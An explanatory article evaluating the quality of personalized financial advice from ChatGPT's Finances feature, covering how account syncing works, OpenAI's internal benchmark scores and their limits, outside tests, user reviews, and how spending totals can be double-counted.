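# GPT-5.5 and the quality of ChatGPT's personalized financial advice

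## What did OpenAI release, what did it claim, and how does the feature work?

Finances, a ChatGPT feature available only in the United States, connects to a user's financial accounts and answers questions using the data in them. Someone who has linked a checking account, two credit cards and a retirement fund can ask where last month's money went or how soon they could pay off a card. PPC Land's *ChatGPT can read your bank statements now* lists OpenAI's suggested uses, which include goal planning, subscription audits, and reviews of past travel spending and investment risk.

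OpenAI released a preview of the feature on 15 May 2026 to subscribers of Pro, ChatGPT's most expensive plan for individuals. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial goals. The preview added a connection to users' real financial accounts. American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* reports that OpenAI had also hired Ethan Bloch, who used to run the AI personal finance startup Hiro Finance, and his team for the work.

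### Two claims in one announcement

GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, is a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to requests. It came in several versions. GPT-5.5 Thinking, which handled Finances questions by default at launch, is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through intermediate steps before it answers. Pro subscribers could also choose a stronger version, GPT-5.5 Pro.

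OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) credits GPT-5.5 with improving ChatGPT's reasoning on the "complex, context-dependent questions" that come up in personal finance. It also says that once a user connects accounts, ChatGPT can combine that reasoning with the user's real finances and stated goals to give help that "feels more personal and complete".

Either of these claims could be true without the other, although the announcement more or less combines them. A better model should give better answers even to someone who types in a salary and a loan balance by hand. Account data would make almost any model's answer more personal, even if the answer is wrong. A budget that names the right shops and amounts can still contain bad arithmetic or a bad recommendation.

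OpenAI also gave very different kinds of support for the two claims. For the claim about reasoning, it cited an internal benchmark, built with finance professionals, on which GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. For the claim about account data, it gave no test results, only an example and a quotation. The example shows ChatGPT answering the same savings question with and without Finances. The quotation is from a Pro tester, a psychologist who credited the feature with a workable plan for paying off a mortgage. "Feels more personal" is also a modest promise, because it describes the user's impression of an answer and leaves open whether the answer is right.

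### Who has Finances, and which model answers now

OpenAI widened access in steps over about five months and replaced the models in ChatGPT several times during that period. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The November entry comes from *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that republishes such notes.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Finances | Main chat model on the plans concerned |
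|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Opens to Pro, on the web and iPhone | GPT-5.5 Thinking, the stated default for Finances |
| 25–26 June | Opens to Plus; arrives on Android | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 August | None | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol on Plus and Pro |
| 21 September | Adds Experian credit reports and scores for Plus and Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 2 October | Opens to Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna on Free and Go |
| 7 October | None | GPT-6 Sol on Plus and Pro |
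| 23 November | None | GPT-6.2 on Plus and Pro |

Experian is one of the three large American credit bureaus, companies that keep records of how people borrow and repay. OpenAI made Experian's reports available to paying subscribers shortly before it opened Finances to everyone else. OpenAI's current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, lists the reports as available on all four plans.

In the right-hand column, only the first row is based on a statement specifically about Finances. OpenAI's current help page for the feature doesn't name a model, so the other rows are inferred from the models used in ordinary chat. That inference seems fairly safe because users can ask finance questions in any regular ChatGPT conversation, with their connected data available, but OpenAI could in principle route those questions to a different model.

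On that reading, Plus and Pro subscribers now get a version of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI tuned for everyday conversation. Pro subscribers can instead pick GPT-6 Pro, which runs on a larger model, GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide to what each plan offers as of early December, does not list GPT-5.5. Its absence is consistent with OpenAI's statement in June that it generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor comes out, since GPT-5.6 was out by early July.

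OpenAI's documents conflict on which model Free and Go users get. The release note of 7 October lists GPT-6 Luna, while the guide to current models still lists GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna is the cheapest and fastest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) explained in July that the family's flagship, Sol, was only for paying users. When OpenAI made Luna the free default in August, The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* warned that many people assume all versions of ChatGPT are alike, and reported from The Decoder's own testing that the difference in quality between the plans was hard to miss.

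For paying users, the wording of OpenAI's May claim is out of date, but its substance is probably still right. GPT-6.2 is two generations newer than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports general gains for it. At the lowest reasoning setting tested, it scored 65% on an internal set of expert-level tasks, compared with 52% for GPT-6. Those are not personal finance tasks, though, and OpenAI's notes on GPT-6.2 don't include a new score on the finance benchmark.

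OpenAI's claim doesn't extend to free users. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* announced the model for paid plans, and when Finances reached Free and Go in October, the default model on those plans was already Luna. The scores OpenAI published in May are for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Pro, not Luna. Luna might do as well on these questions as GPT-5.5 Thinking did, since a newer small model may well match an older large one.

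Even paying users with the same plan and bank data can get answers of different quality, as can one person on different days. In May, ChatGPT used a reasoning model by default for conversations with connected accounts. Its menu now offers thinking levels from Instant, which gives quick replies, to Extra High, and in September OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically moving Plus and Pro users from Instant to a slower, more careful setting. The help page for Finances does not specify a thinking level. A subscriber who leaves the menu on Instant and asks whether to refinance a mortgage may therefore get a quick answer to a question the launch version would have reasoned through. Usage limits can have a similar effect, because ChatGPT may switch to a different model when a user reaches one.

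This affects how to interpret evidence about the feature, because a trial from May or June most likely tested GPT-5.5, while one from October on a free account tested a different model.

### From account to answer

To connect accounts, the user opens Finances in the sidebar or types a request in any chat. ChatGPT then sends the user to Plaid, a company that passes account data from more than 12,000 financial institutions to apps. The user signs in through Plaid and chooses which institutions to connect. The Experian connection is separate, has its own identity check, and doesn't require a linked bank.

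Next comes syncing. Plaid delivers the data, and ChatGPT sorts the transactions into categories such as groceries, dining and transportation. This usually takes a few minutes and occasionally several hours, and afterwards the accounts sync automatically. Four types of account information come through:

- balances
- transactions
- investments
- liabilities, meaning loans and other debts

ChatGPT does not receive full account numbers, and it receives only what each institution chooses to share, which can be much less than the list suggests. A bank may share a balance without the full transaction history, or a loan without its due date or annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of borrowing. These gaps matter for advice because, for example, repayment plans usually rank debts by interest rate. Without the rates, ChatGPT has to guess them, ask for them or rank the debts by something else.

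OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can also misclassify transactions, counting transfers between a user's own accounts, card payments and reimbursements as spending. Users can ask which transactions went into a figure, reclassify any that are wrong and have ChatGPT save the correction.

ChatGPT builds a dashboard from the sorted data. Its panels cover spending by category and compared with recent months, upcoming payments, subscriptions, bills, net worth, the mix of investments, daily changes in stock holdings and, for users who have connected Experian, a credit score. A panel appears only when there is enough data to fill it. Much of this resembles what budgeting apps have offered for years, but ChatGPT also lets users ask questions about it in plain language.

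Bank data leaves out a lot of what a human adviser would ask about first. To fill that gap, OpenAI added financial memories, which are facts about goals, debts and plans that a user tells ChatGPT and that it saves for later finance conversations. OpenAI's examples include a car purchase early next year, a loan from one's parents, rent that a partner shares, and a minimum sum to keep in checking. None of these would be obvious from a list of transactions. Without the rent memory, for example, a tenant who pays the landlord in full and gets half back from a partner looks like someone with twice the housing cost. Memories also cover property, private loans and accounts that Plaid can't reach, but they depend on the user knowing what is relevant and keeping it up to date.

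The model answers a user's question using the relevant connected data and the saved memories. OpenAI describes this step only in outline. It says a good reply should account for income, spending, balances, debts, goals and timing, and make clear any assumptions and any need for more information. OpenAI says the reply may also cite the account data behind it, so that the user can check a figure against the original transactions. If there is no citation, the user can ask which data went into the answer.

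The launch announcement shows how Finances changes ChatGPT's answer to a user who wants to save a little more over the next few months. Without Finances, ChatGPT suggests sensible, general steps: picking a target, cutting takeout, canceling unused subscriptions, and automating a weekly transfer. With Finances, it uses the user's $110,000 salary and spending between 1 February and 9 May to set a monthly cap for each category. It estimates savings of about $705 a month and recommends moving $500 of that to savings automatically.

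The second reply is plainly more personal. Its arithmetic is harder to defend. The spending period is 98 days, or about 3.2 months. Dining came to about $1,620, which is roughly $500 a month, so the proposed cap of $450 frees about $50. The reply puts the saving at $150 to $250. The other categories follow the same pattern:

| Category | Actual monthly spending | Proposed monthly limit | Saving the limit implies | Saving in ChatGPT's reply |
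|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining and drinks | about $500 | $450 | about $50 | $150–$250 |
| Shopping | about $390 | $300 | about $90 | $150–$250 |
| Transportation | about $450 | $400 | about $50 | $100–$200 |
| Groceries and household | about $670 | about $545–$650 | about $15–$125 | $100–$150 |

With the $20 to $50 that the reply expects from cancelled subscriptions, the plan frees $230 to $365 a month. That is at most about half of the $705, and less than the $500 automatic transfer the plan calls for, so someone who followed the plan exactly would fall short every month. The savings may be relative to the user's most expensive months, which the reply doesn't show. This is also a single demonstration, and OpenAI didn't name the model or present it as a test. But OpenAI chose this example to show what account data adds, and the data made the answer more specific without making it correct.

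### What it cannot do, and what OpenAI does not promise

Finances can read account data but cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, open or close accounts, or change retirement contributions or account settings. It can organize tax information, explain tax concepts and point out deductions that may be worth considering, but it does not file returns. It also cannot dispute errors on a credit report.

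In May, OpenAI said it wanted to expand the feature through a partnership with Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software. It said a user might go from a card recommendation to the odds of approval and then to an application, or from a question about selling stock to a tax estimate and an appointment with a tax expert. The current help page describes connections only through Plaid and Experian.

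ChatGPT Wallet, a newer feature with a similar-sounding purpose, is easy to confuse with Finances. Bonk (2026) reported in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* that OpenAI introduced Wallet on 13 November to let its AI agents make purchases on a user's behalf. The user saves a card and approves each purchase. Wallet is separate from Finances and does not give Finances any control over the connected accounts.

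The user's general ChatGPT settings control whether OpenAI may train models on finance conversations. When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but information already in a chat stays there until the user deletes the chat.

OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary (someone legally bound to act in the client's interest), a registered investment adviser (the American legal category for firms and people who register with regulators to give investment advice for pay), a broker-dealer, a tax preparer or a law firm. It says that ChatGPT's replies are for information and planning only and that users are responsible for their decisions. It recommends consulting a qualified professional before any decision with legal, tax or investment consequences. The launch announcement includes a shorter disclaimer that ChatGPT does not replace professional financial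 advice.

OpenAI's disclaimers fit awkwardly with the uses it suggests. Planning how to pay off debt, judging a portfolio's risk and working out when to buy a house are what people go to financial advisers for. American Banker quotes Zach Perret, Plaid's chief executive, welcoming the launch as a step towards "sophisticated, personalized financial advice". As far as OpenAI is concerned, the disclaimers settle who is responsible for a bad decision, but the replies still look like advice to a user who has asked what to do and received a plan with dollar amounts.

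## How did OpenAI score the advice, and what do the scores show?

OpenAI bases its claim about GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark, a fixed set of tasks it can use to score successive models. OpenAI developed the scoring criteria with experts. More than 50 finance professionals from what OpenAI calls "leading institutions" then graded ChatGPT's performance on challenging personal finance tasks. The final score, out of 100, is a weighted composite of the response's accuracy and the experts' grades for its quality.

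PPC Land lists the scores of five models:

| Model | Type | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Reasoning, stronger version | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | Reasoning | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Reasoning | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Fast | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Fast | 59.4 |

OpenAI scored ChatGPT's models, but it doesn't say whether the tasks included data from connected accounts, so it's unclear whether the scores also apply to Finances.

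### A newer model, or more time to think?

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account* compared GPT-5.5 Thinking's score of 79 with the older GPT-5.3 Instant's 59.4. Unlike GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Thinking is a reasoning model, so the 19.6-point gain may not come from the newer generation alone.

The score for GPT-5.5 Instant helps roughly separate the two effects. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 5.7 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant, an older model of the same fast type. GPT-5.5 Thinking scores another 13.9 points higher. By this comparison, about 70% of the gain comes from reasoning and about 30% from the newer generation. The split might be different if OpenAI had included a GPT-5.3 reasoning model.

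GPT-5.5 scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous reasoning model. This comparison is probably the fairest test of "recent advances in GPT-5.5".

Whether 2.4 points means anything depends on how many tasks there were. Suppose there were 100, and a model's scores typically varied by 15 points from task to task. Each model's average would then have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the difference between two models could easily be off by 2 points through chance alone. With 1,000 tasks, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same gain. (Giving both models the same tasks, as OpenAI presumably did, would reduce the error in either case.)

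GPT-5.3 Instant is still a reasonable baseline. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a study of chatbots' saving and investment advice, ran its main OpenAI model at a low reasoning setting because fast, low-compute models serve most consumer queries. Users who switched from asking GPT-5.3 Instant about money to the launch version of Finances got the full 19.6-point improvement, whatever caused it.

A user can lose most of the gain by choosing a faster setting. On OpenAI's own scale, the gap between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant was nearly six times the gap between GPT-5.5 Thinking and its predecessor. For a question about a mortgage, the thinking level in ChatGPT's menu may matter more than having the latest model.

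### What a score of 79 can hide

A score of 79 is an average, not the percentage of answers that were right. Very different sets of answers can produce the same score.

Two hypothetical models each answer the same 100 questions from 100 different people. Every answer from Model A scores 79 and has a minor flaw, such as a slightly low estimate of closing costs, that costs the user $50. Model B scores 83 on each of 95 questions, with flaws that cost $40 per answer, and 3 on each of the other five. One of those five answers is advice to a 45-year-old to empty a retirement account to pay off a mortgage, with no mention of the income tax or the early-withdrawal penalty. Each of the five bad answers costs the user $20,000.

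| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 100 answers at 79 | 95 answers at 83, five at 3 |
| Average score | 79 | 79 |
| Total cost of the flaws | $5,000 | $103,800 |
| Average cost per person | $50 | $1,038 |

The two models have the same average score, but Model B's advice loses about 20 times as much money. Trying both models might not reveal this difference. Someone who asked each model five of the questions would have about a 77% chance of seeing none of Model B's disastrous answers and concluding that it was the better model.

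A composite score can also hide which kind of mistake a model makes. If quality and accuracy count equally, a model with 90 for quality and 68 for accuracy scores 79, and so does a model with those two numbers swapped. The first writes thoughtful, well-organized answers that too often contain errors, which is arguably more dangerous because readers are less likely to double-check them. If quality counted for 70% of the total, the first model would score 83.4 and the second 74.6, a gap more than twice the one between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Thinking.

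OpenAI has used a more informative format for a benchmark of life science tasks. *Introducing life sci bench* reports both an average score and a pass rate, which is the percentage of tasks on which a model reaches 70%. By that measure, Model A would pass every task and Model B would pass 95% of them. The pass rate would show that Model B fails some tasks, though not how badly.

### What OpenAI has not published

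Several facts that a reader would need in order to interpret the 79 are missing from the announcement:

- the tasks, and how many there were
- the weights on quality and accuracy, and the method for judging accuracy
- how far the graders agreed with each other
- whether the graders knew which model had written an answer
- what a human adviser would score on the same tasks
- whether the tasks used connected account data

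OpenAI's June update to the announcement added nothing about the benchmark, and no later publication seems to have filled the gaps.

The missing human score may be the most serious of these. A 79 would be remarkable if experienced advisers scored 75 with the same graders, but it would leave ChatGPT well behind them if they scored 95. Grader agreement also affects how to interpret the score, because financial professionals disagree about many questions, such as whether to pay off a cheap mortgage early or invest the money. If one grader would give an answer 90 and another would give it 70, a model's score depends partly on who graded it.

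OpenAI doesn't say whether the models were tested with connected accounts. It says the professionals helped "evaluate this experience", which could mean that they tried Finances with accounts connected. But the chart includes GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, both older than the default model at launch. OpenAI could have run them inside a test version of Finances, pasted invented account data into the questions, or used questions with no account data. Until OpenAI says which, the safest reading is that the benchmark tests the models' answers but not the account connection.

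OpenAI hasn't named the 50 professionals either. One named outside evaluator, Daniel McCarthy, had a different job. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *OpenAI Taps Smith's Daniel McCarthy* (2026) describes how McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, joined the early testing group and gave feedback on how consumers might use the tools. He praised the convenience of asking about subscriptions or two years of air travel in plain English. His comments describe using the connected feature and don't grade the quality of its financial advice.

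OpenAI has been much more open about some of its other tests. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents an open benchmark of mental health conversations, built with more than 80 licensed experts and accompanied by a paper. GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, covers 44 occupations, including personal financial advisors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, experts compared AI work with human work without knowing which was which, and OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. So OpenAI knows how to publish an expert-graded benchmark that outsiders can inspect, and how to include a human comparison. It hasn't explained why it didn't do so for finance, though it may have had good reasons, such as keeping the tasks out of future models' training data.

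OpenAI's newer benchmark, *LifeVal*, published in November, measures how well models help people complete everyday tasks, including managing finances. 박 (2026) extracted the scores from OpenAI's charts in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*. GPT-5.5 averaged 77.4% across 169 tasks, compared with 73.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These averages mix money with childcare, shopping and government forms, so they don't show how much of any gain came from finance. OpenAI left the full task list and the grading method out of this announcement too.

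### Outside tests of personal finance knowledge

The most detailed outside comparison covers GPT-5.4, the generation before GPT-5.5, and uses no account data. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) produced 199 multiple-choice questions on personal finance from a 2012 textbook on lifetime financial planning. They sorted the questions by topic to show where a model is weak.

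Two AI models did most of the work of writing the questions. For each one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro built a chain of reasoning from a chapter of the textbook, then wrote a question whose solution followed it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checked the reasoning, the correct answer and the wrong options, and sent faulty questions back for repair. Writing the reasoning first matters because checking a worked solution is easier than solving a problem from scratch. A doctoral student in finance then independently solved a sample of the questions. The student found no errors in the answer key for 22 questions picked at random, and one error in the key for 26 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had answered incorrectly.

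The table gives the percentage of correct answers on selected topics. The bottom row is calculated from the scores on all 11 topics.

| Topic | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management and mortgages | 53% | 68% | 84% |
| Income tax planning | 75% | 100% | 70% |
| Time value of money and interest | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| Buying versus renting a home | 95% | 100% | 100% |
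| Retirement planning and pensions | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Life insurance | 50% | 94% | 83% |
| All 199 questions | 81% | 93% | 91% |

GPT-5.4 did very well on housing and retirement but poorly on debt and life insurance. The overall score of 81% alone would not have shown this difference. The weakness on debt is especially important because paying off loans and cards is one of the main things people might want Finances to help with.

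This is limited evidence, partly because each topic has only about 18 questions, so one more right answer raises a score by five or six percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also had an advantage because they wrote and checked the questions they later answered. If either model was confidently wrong about a question, its answer might have become the "correct" one, although the student's checks suggest that this was rare.

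Surprisingly, GPT-4.1-mini, a much smaller and older OpenAI model, also got about 81% overall, and 84% on debt. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 answered with little step-by-step reasoning. Islam and colleagues report that, across this benchmark and two others, it produced about 740 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, while GPT-4.1-mini produced about 2,100. If so, GPT-5.4's result is better evidence about ChatGPT on a fast setting than about GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it would fit the large gap between fast and reasoning models in OpenAI's own scores.

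GPT-5.5 does not seem to have a published score from any outside test of personal finance knowledge. The nearest result is a 60% score on FinanceAgent, reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews personal finance features in ChatGPT Pro* (2026). That benchmark covers the work of financial analysts, such as going through companies' earnings reports, so the score may not reflect how well the model handles household budgets. *AI Financial Advice* used GPT-5.2 for its main analysis and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra as a check, but did not test GPT-5.5.

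Origin, a competitor that sells its own AI financial adviser, reports exam scores instead. Origin's *ChatGPT Scored 82.5 on Its Own Personal Finance Benchmark* claims that its product got 98.3% on 6,000 sample questions for the exam that certified financial planners (CFPs) must pass, compared with 93.8% for GPT-5, an older model than GPT-5.5. Origin accuses OpenAI of grading its own product, but Origin also ran this test itself, and its own product came first. The article's headline also refers to "the actual CFP exam", although the article describes sample questions.

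Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show that ChatGPT got worse between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, because the scores of 93.8% and 79 are not on the same scale. An exam question supplies the facts and has one right answer, while OpenAI's graders judged whole responses to tasks that OpenAI had picked for being difficult.

### The case for expert grading, and its limits

OpenAI's basic method is sensible, despite the gaps in what it has disclosed. A good answer to "Can I afford a $500,000 house?" might include questions about other debts, give a range instead of one figure, and point out that the result depends on how long the buyer plans to stay. Multiple-choice questions can't measure any of that. Islam and colleagues chose multiple choice because a computer can score it without subjective judgment, and they acknowledge that it may not capture every form of reasoning. Experts who read the whole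 answer can notice a missing question or an unstated assumption. But they are expensive, so many developers now use AI models as graders, even though these models tend to give higher scores to long or confident answers.

Using hard tasks makes sense too. Most of the easy and medium questions that Islam and colleagues tried were straightforward for the models tested, so the results did little to distinguish between the models. The 23-point spread on OpenAI's benchmark shows that its tasks did separate them. OpenAI also published some unflattering numbers, including a score of only 65.1 for GPT-5.5 Instant, a version of the model it was promoting.

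The ranking of the models is probably more trustworthy than their scores. Strict graders or unusually hard tasks would have lowered every model's score, but the reasoning models would most likely still have scored well above the fast ones. The absolute score of 79 out of 100 depends on how strict the graders were and how hard the tasks were, which are unknown. The scores can support the claim that GPT-5.5 Thinking gives better financial answers than GPT-5.3 Instant, but they can't show that the answers are good enough to act on.

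*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) argues that no financial institution should approve an AI system for use on benchmark results alone. The paper comes from Prometeia, a company that has validated AI applications for financial institutions. It says that deciding whether a system is good enough requires validation, which means gathering evidence that the whole system, as people will actually use it, is fit for its purpose.

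Their main reason is that a benchmark usually tests a model by itself, while a deployed system has many other parts that can fail. In Finances, every answer depends on the syncing and sorting that come before it. If ChatGPT has filed a transfer to savings as spending, it can advise a careful saver to cut back even when the model's reasoning is perfect. Suppose the data were right in 90% of conversations and the model reasoned correctly in 90%, with the errors independent. Only 81% of the answers would then rest on both good data and good reasoning, and a test of the model alone would not show the drop from 90%.

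Payzun and colleagues also warn that averages "can hide severe rare failures", which is the problem with Model B. They recommend reporting results by category, reporting the worst failures, and deliberately testing high-risk cases. For Finances, that might mean scoring questions about debt separately and listing the most expensive mistakes the graders found.

This standard is demanding and was written with banks and their regulators in mind, but if anything, the consumer product needs more testing. A bank employee who uses an AI system usually has colleagues and procedures to catch its mistakes, while someone asking ChatGPT about a mortgage at home may have neither. OpenAI's disclaimers do point users to a professional for big decisions, and the paper is a position paper that doesn't measure how often systems with high benchmark scores go on to fail.

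Payzun and colleagues want institutions to retest a system on known failures and high-risk cases whenever its model changes, because a newer model can score higher on a benchmark and still get worse in other ways, such as how it uses tools or responds to small changes in wording. This advice applies particularly well to Finances, whose model has changed since May. OpenAI may well have retested Finances after each change, but the only scores it has published on its finance benchmark are for GPT-5.5 and older models.

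## How good is the advice on budgeting and spending?

OpenAI has not published a separate benchmark score for budgeting. The closest things to tests of Finances itself are hands-on reviews, in which people try the feature on their own accounts. Few go into much detail. Two that do are by the same TechRadar writer, who connected some of his accounts in the summer of 2026.

### Two months with connected accounts

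In TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature*, published on 1 July, the reviewer asked ChatGPT how much he had spent on eating out that year. It broke the spending down by restaurant, included delivery orders, and noted a recent rise. He attributed the rise to pleasant weather, because he had been walking into town for meals more often. He also recognized a few spikes as birthdays and family celebrations.

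When he asked which subscriptions he was paying for, ChatGPT listed his recurring charges for streaming, software and other services. It suggested he consider whether each one was still worth paying for. He called this one of the most practical moments of the trial.

He also asked what had changed in his spending that month. ChatGPT picked out a few large purchases at places new to his records and asked whether he wanted to know more about them. He said they were gifts, and ChatGPT concluded that they explained much of the increase and that his everyday spending had stayed fairly steady.

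In this last exchange, the most encouraging part of the review, ChatGPT raised the unusual purchases itself but needed the user to explain them. Account data shows a shop, a date and an amount, but not who a purchase was for. Suppose someone usually spends $2,400 a month and this month spent $2,900, including $450 on gifts. Without knowing about the gifts, ChatGPT might tell that person to cut back by $500. Excluding the gifts, spending rose by only $50, so there is little to fix.

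The reviewer compared the answers with his memory and doesn't report checking any of the figures against his bank or card statements. Memory is a good test of the pattern of his spending but a poor test of the amounts. If ChatGPT had overstated every restaurant bill by 20%, he would have seen the same recent rise and the same birthday spikes. He doesn't name the model, but it was most likely GPT-5.5, because ChatGPT Plus subscribers had received Finances less than a week earlier.

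Eight weeks later, TechRadar's *I’ve been using ChatGPT to keep my spending in check* put his savings at about $67 in a typical month:

| Change | Monthly saving | ChatGPT's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Canceled a streaming add-on | $11.99 | Flagged the service as unusually expensive in a weekly report |
| Canceled a music app | $9.99 | Helped him spot a trial that had turned into a paid subscription |
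| Got an internet discount back | $10 | Noticed the higher bill and drafted talking points for the phone call |
| Spent less on food delivery | about $35 | Suggested picking up orders instead |

The savings in the top three rows, about $32 a month, are easy to verify because a canceled subscription or a lower internet bill shows up on the next statement. The delivery figure is less certain because, as the reviewer says, food costs vary, and a month with fewer takeout evenings could produce the same drop without any advice. ChatGPT also identified a habit of small purchases at convenience stores. The reviewer says that knowing about it changed his behavior, but he doesn't quantify the effect.

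The reviewer saved $67 a month, or about $800 a year, which is a decent return on a few conversations. None of it required sophisticated financial reasoning. He had paid nearly $60 for the music app before he noticed, and anyone reading the statements line by line would have found the charge, as would many budgeting apps. ChatGPT helped by bringing up the streaming charge in a weekly report, without his having to look for it, and by helping him argue with the internet company. Plus subscribers were using GPT-5.6 Sol by the end of the two months, so the results can't all be credited to GPT-5.5. The reviewer still wouldn't consult ChatGPT first on a big financial decision.

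These reviews are limited because each covers only one person's finances. Someone with irregular income, several joint accounts or a small business run from a personal card would give ChatGPT much harder data to sort. Journalists who write about a new feature also tend to ask the questions its maker suggests. TechRadar's reviewer used a question about eating out that ChatGPT had suggested, and his subscription question matches one on OpenAI's help page almost word for word.

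### What ChatGPT can do from a list

Much of this works without connected accounts. For Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to audit my subscriptions*, a writer spent several days collecting screenshots of her subscriptions from Apple, Google Play, Amazon, PayPal, and her card and bank statements. She gave them to ChatGPT and asked it to add up the cost, find overlaps and sort each service into "Keep, Investigate or Cancel". The total was nearly $166 a month, or almost $2,000 a year. ChatGPT flagged several services that offered similar benefits. She says the method can catch overlaps such as paying both Apple and Google for storage.

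The $2,000 is what she was spending, not what she saved, and she doesn't say how much she canceled. As with the TechRadar reviews, there is no sign that she checked ChatGPT's addition, although a list of subscriptions is short enough to check with a phone calculator.

Her method and the connected one are likely to miss different things. A person making a list by hand can easily leave out forgotten subscriptions, which are the ones most worth canceling. Connected accounts should reveal those charges. But the record of a payment to Apple or Amazon may show only the company's name and a total, while a screenshot of the Apple subscription page shows which services the money paid for. Connected accounts may also miss annual subscriptions. OpenAI warns that some institutions provide limited transaction history, and if a bank shares only six months, a plan that renewed eight months ago won't appear.

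ChatGPT can also help before money is spent. In *I asked ChatGPT to stop me buying things I don't need*, Barlow describes asking ChatGPT to talk him out of purchases. It made him consider what problem an item would solve, what he already owned and whether something cheaper would do, but it agreed that he should replace a faulty microwave. Barlow's prices are in pounds, and Finances works only in the United States, so he was almost certainly using ChatGPT without account data. He found it useful because it restored some of the friction that online shops try to remove. This is a claim about his own habits, so it doesn't depend on account data.

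### How a spending total goes wrong

The hard part of answering a question such as "How much did I spend in June?" is deciding what to add up. A bank records money entering and leaving an account, but much of the money that leaves hasn't been spent. Plaid, which supplies the data, treats covering all of a user's accounts and making sense of the activity in them as separate requirements for a product like this one.

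Besides the transfers, card payments and reimbursements already mentioned, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can count duplicate pending charges as spending:

- **Transfers.** Someone moves $500 from checking to savings. The checking account shows $500 going out, but the person is no poorer.
- **Card payments.** The purchases on a credit card are spending. Paying the bill settles a debt for those same purchases, so counting both doubles the amount.
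- **Reimbursements.** An employee pays $800 for a hotel on a work trip, and the employer pays it back two weeks later. The true cost is zero, but the hotel can still appear under travel.
- **Duplicate pending charges.** A card purchase usually appears first as pending and then as final. If both records stay in the data, one dinner becomes two. Matching them can be difficult because the amounts may differ, as when a restaurant adds the tip afterwards.

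All four errors push the total up. Missing data tends to push it down, because purchases made on an unconnected card or after the last successful sync aren't counted. The two effects can cancel out, so the total can look about right despite the errors.

OpenAI doesn't say how often any of these errors occurs. Budgeting software has dealt with transfers and card payments for many years, so ChatGPT may well get most of the ordinary cases right. Scenario tests such as Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* can't show how often the errors occur, because journalists made up the scenarios and the chatbots had no real accounts to sort.

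### A $1,000 card bill, counted twice

A hypothetical user takes home $4,000 in June. She pays $1,600 in rent and utilities from her checking account and buys $1,000 of food, clothes and other things with a credit card. On 30 June she pays the $1,000 card bill from checking. She has connected both accounts.

| | Correct | With the card payment counted |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and utilities | $1,600 | $1,600 |
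| Purchases on the card | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment of the card bill | not spending | $1,000 |
| Total spending | $2,600 | $3,600 |
| Left over from $4,000 | $1,400 | $400 |

The mistake makes her spending look 38% higher than it was and distorts her savings estimate even more. At her current rate, she would save $14,000 in 10 months, but the error makes it look like 35. ChatGPT might then tell her to put off her plans for two years or start cutting her grocery bill.

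The $3,600 total isn't obviously wrong, so she might not question it. The simplest way to catch the error is to ask ChatGPT for the largest transactions in the total, with the date and account for each. A $1,000 payment from checking to the card company will be near the top of the list, and the card account should show a $1,000 credit at about the same time. She can then have ChatGPT reclassify the payment and save the correction.

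She can also check the total without looking at categories at all, using only her balances:

*spending = income − increase in bank balances + increase in card debt*

Suppose her checking account held $2,000 at the start of June and $3,400 at the end, and she owed nothing on the card on either date. Her spending was $4,000 − $1,400 + $0, or $2,600. The card payment doesn't affect the result, because it lowers the bank balance and the card debt by the same amount. This check has to cover every account she used that month, including savings. Money she invested or used to repay loan principal would also count as spending, so she would have to subtract it.

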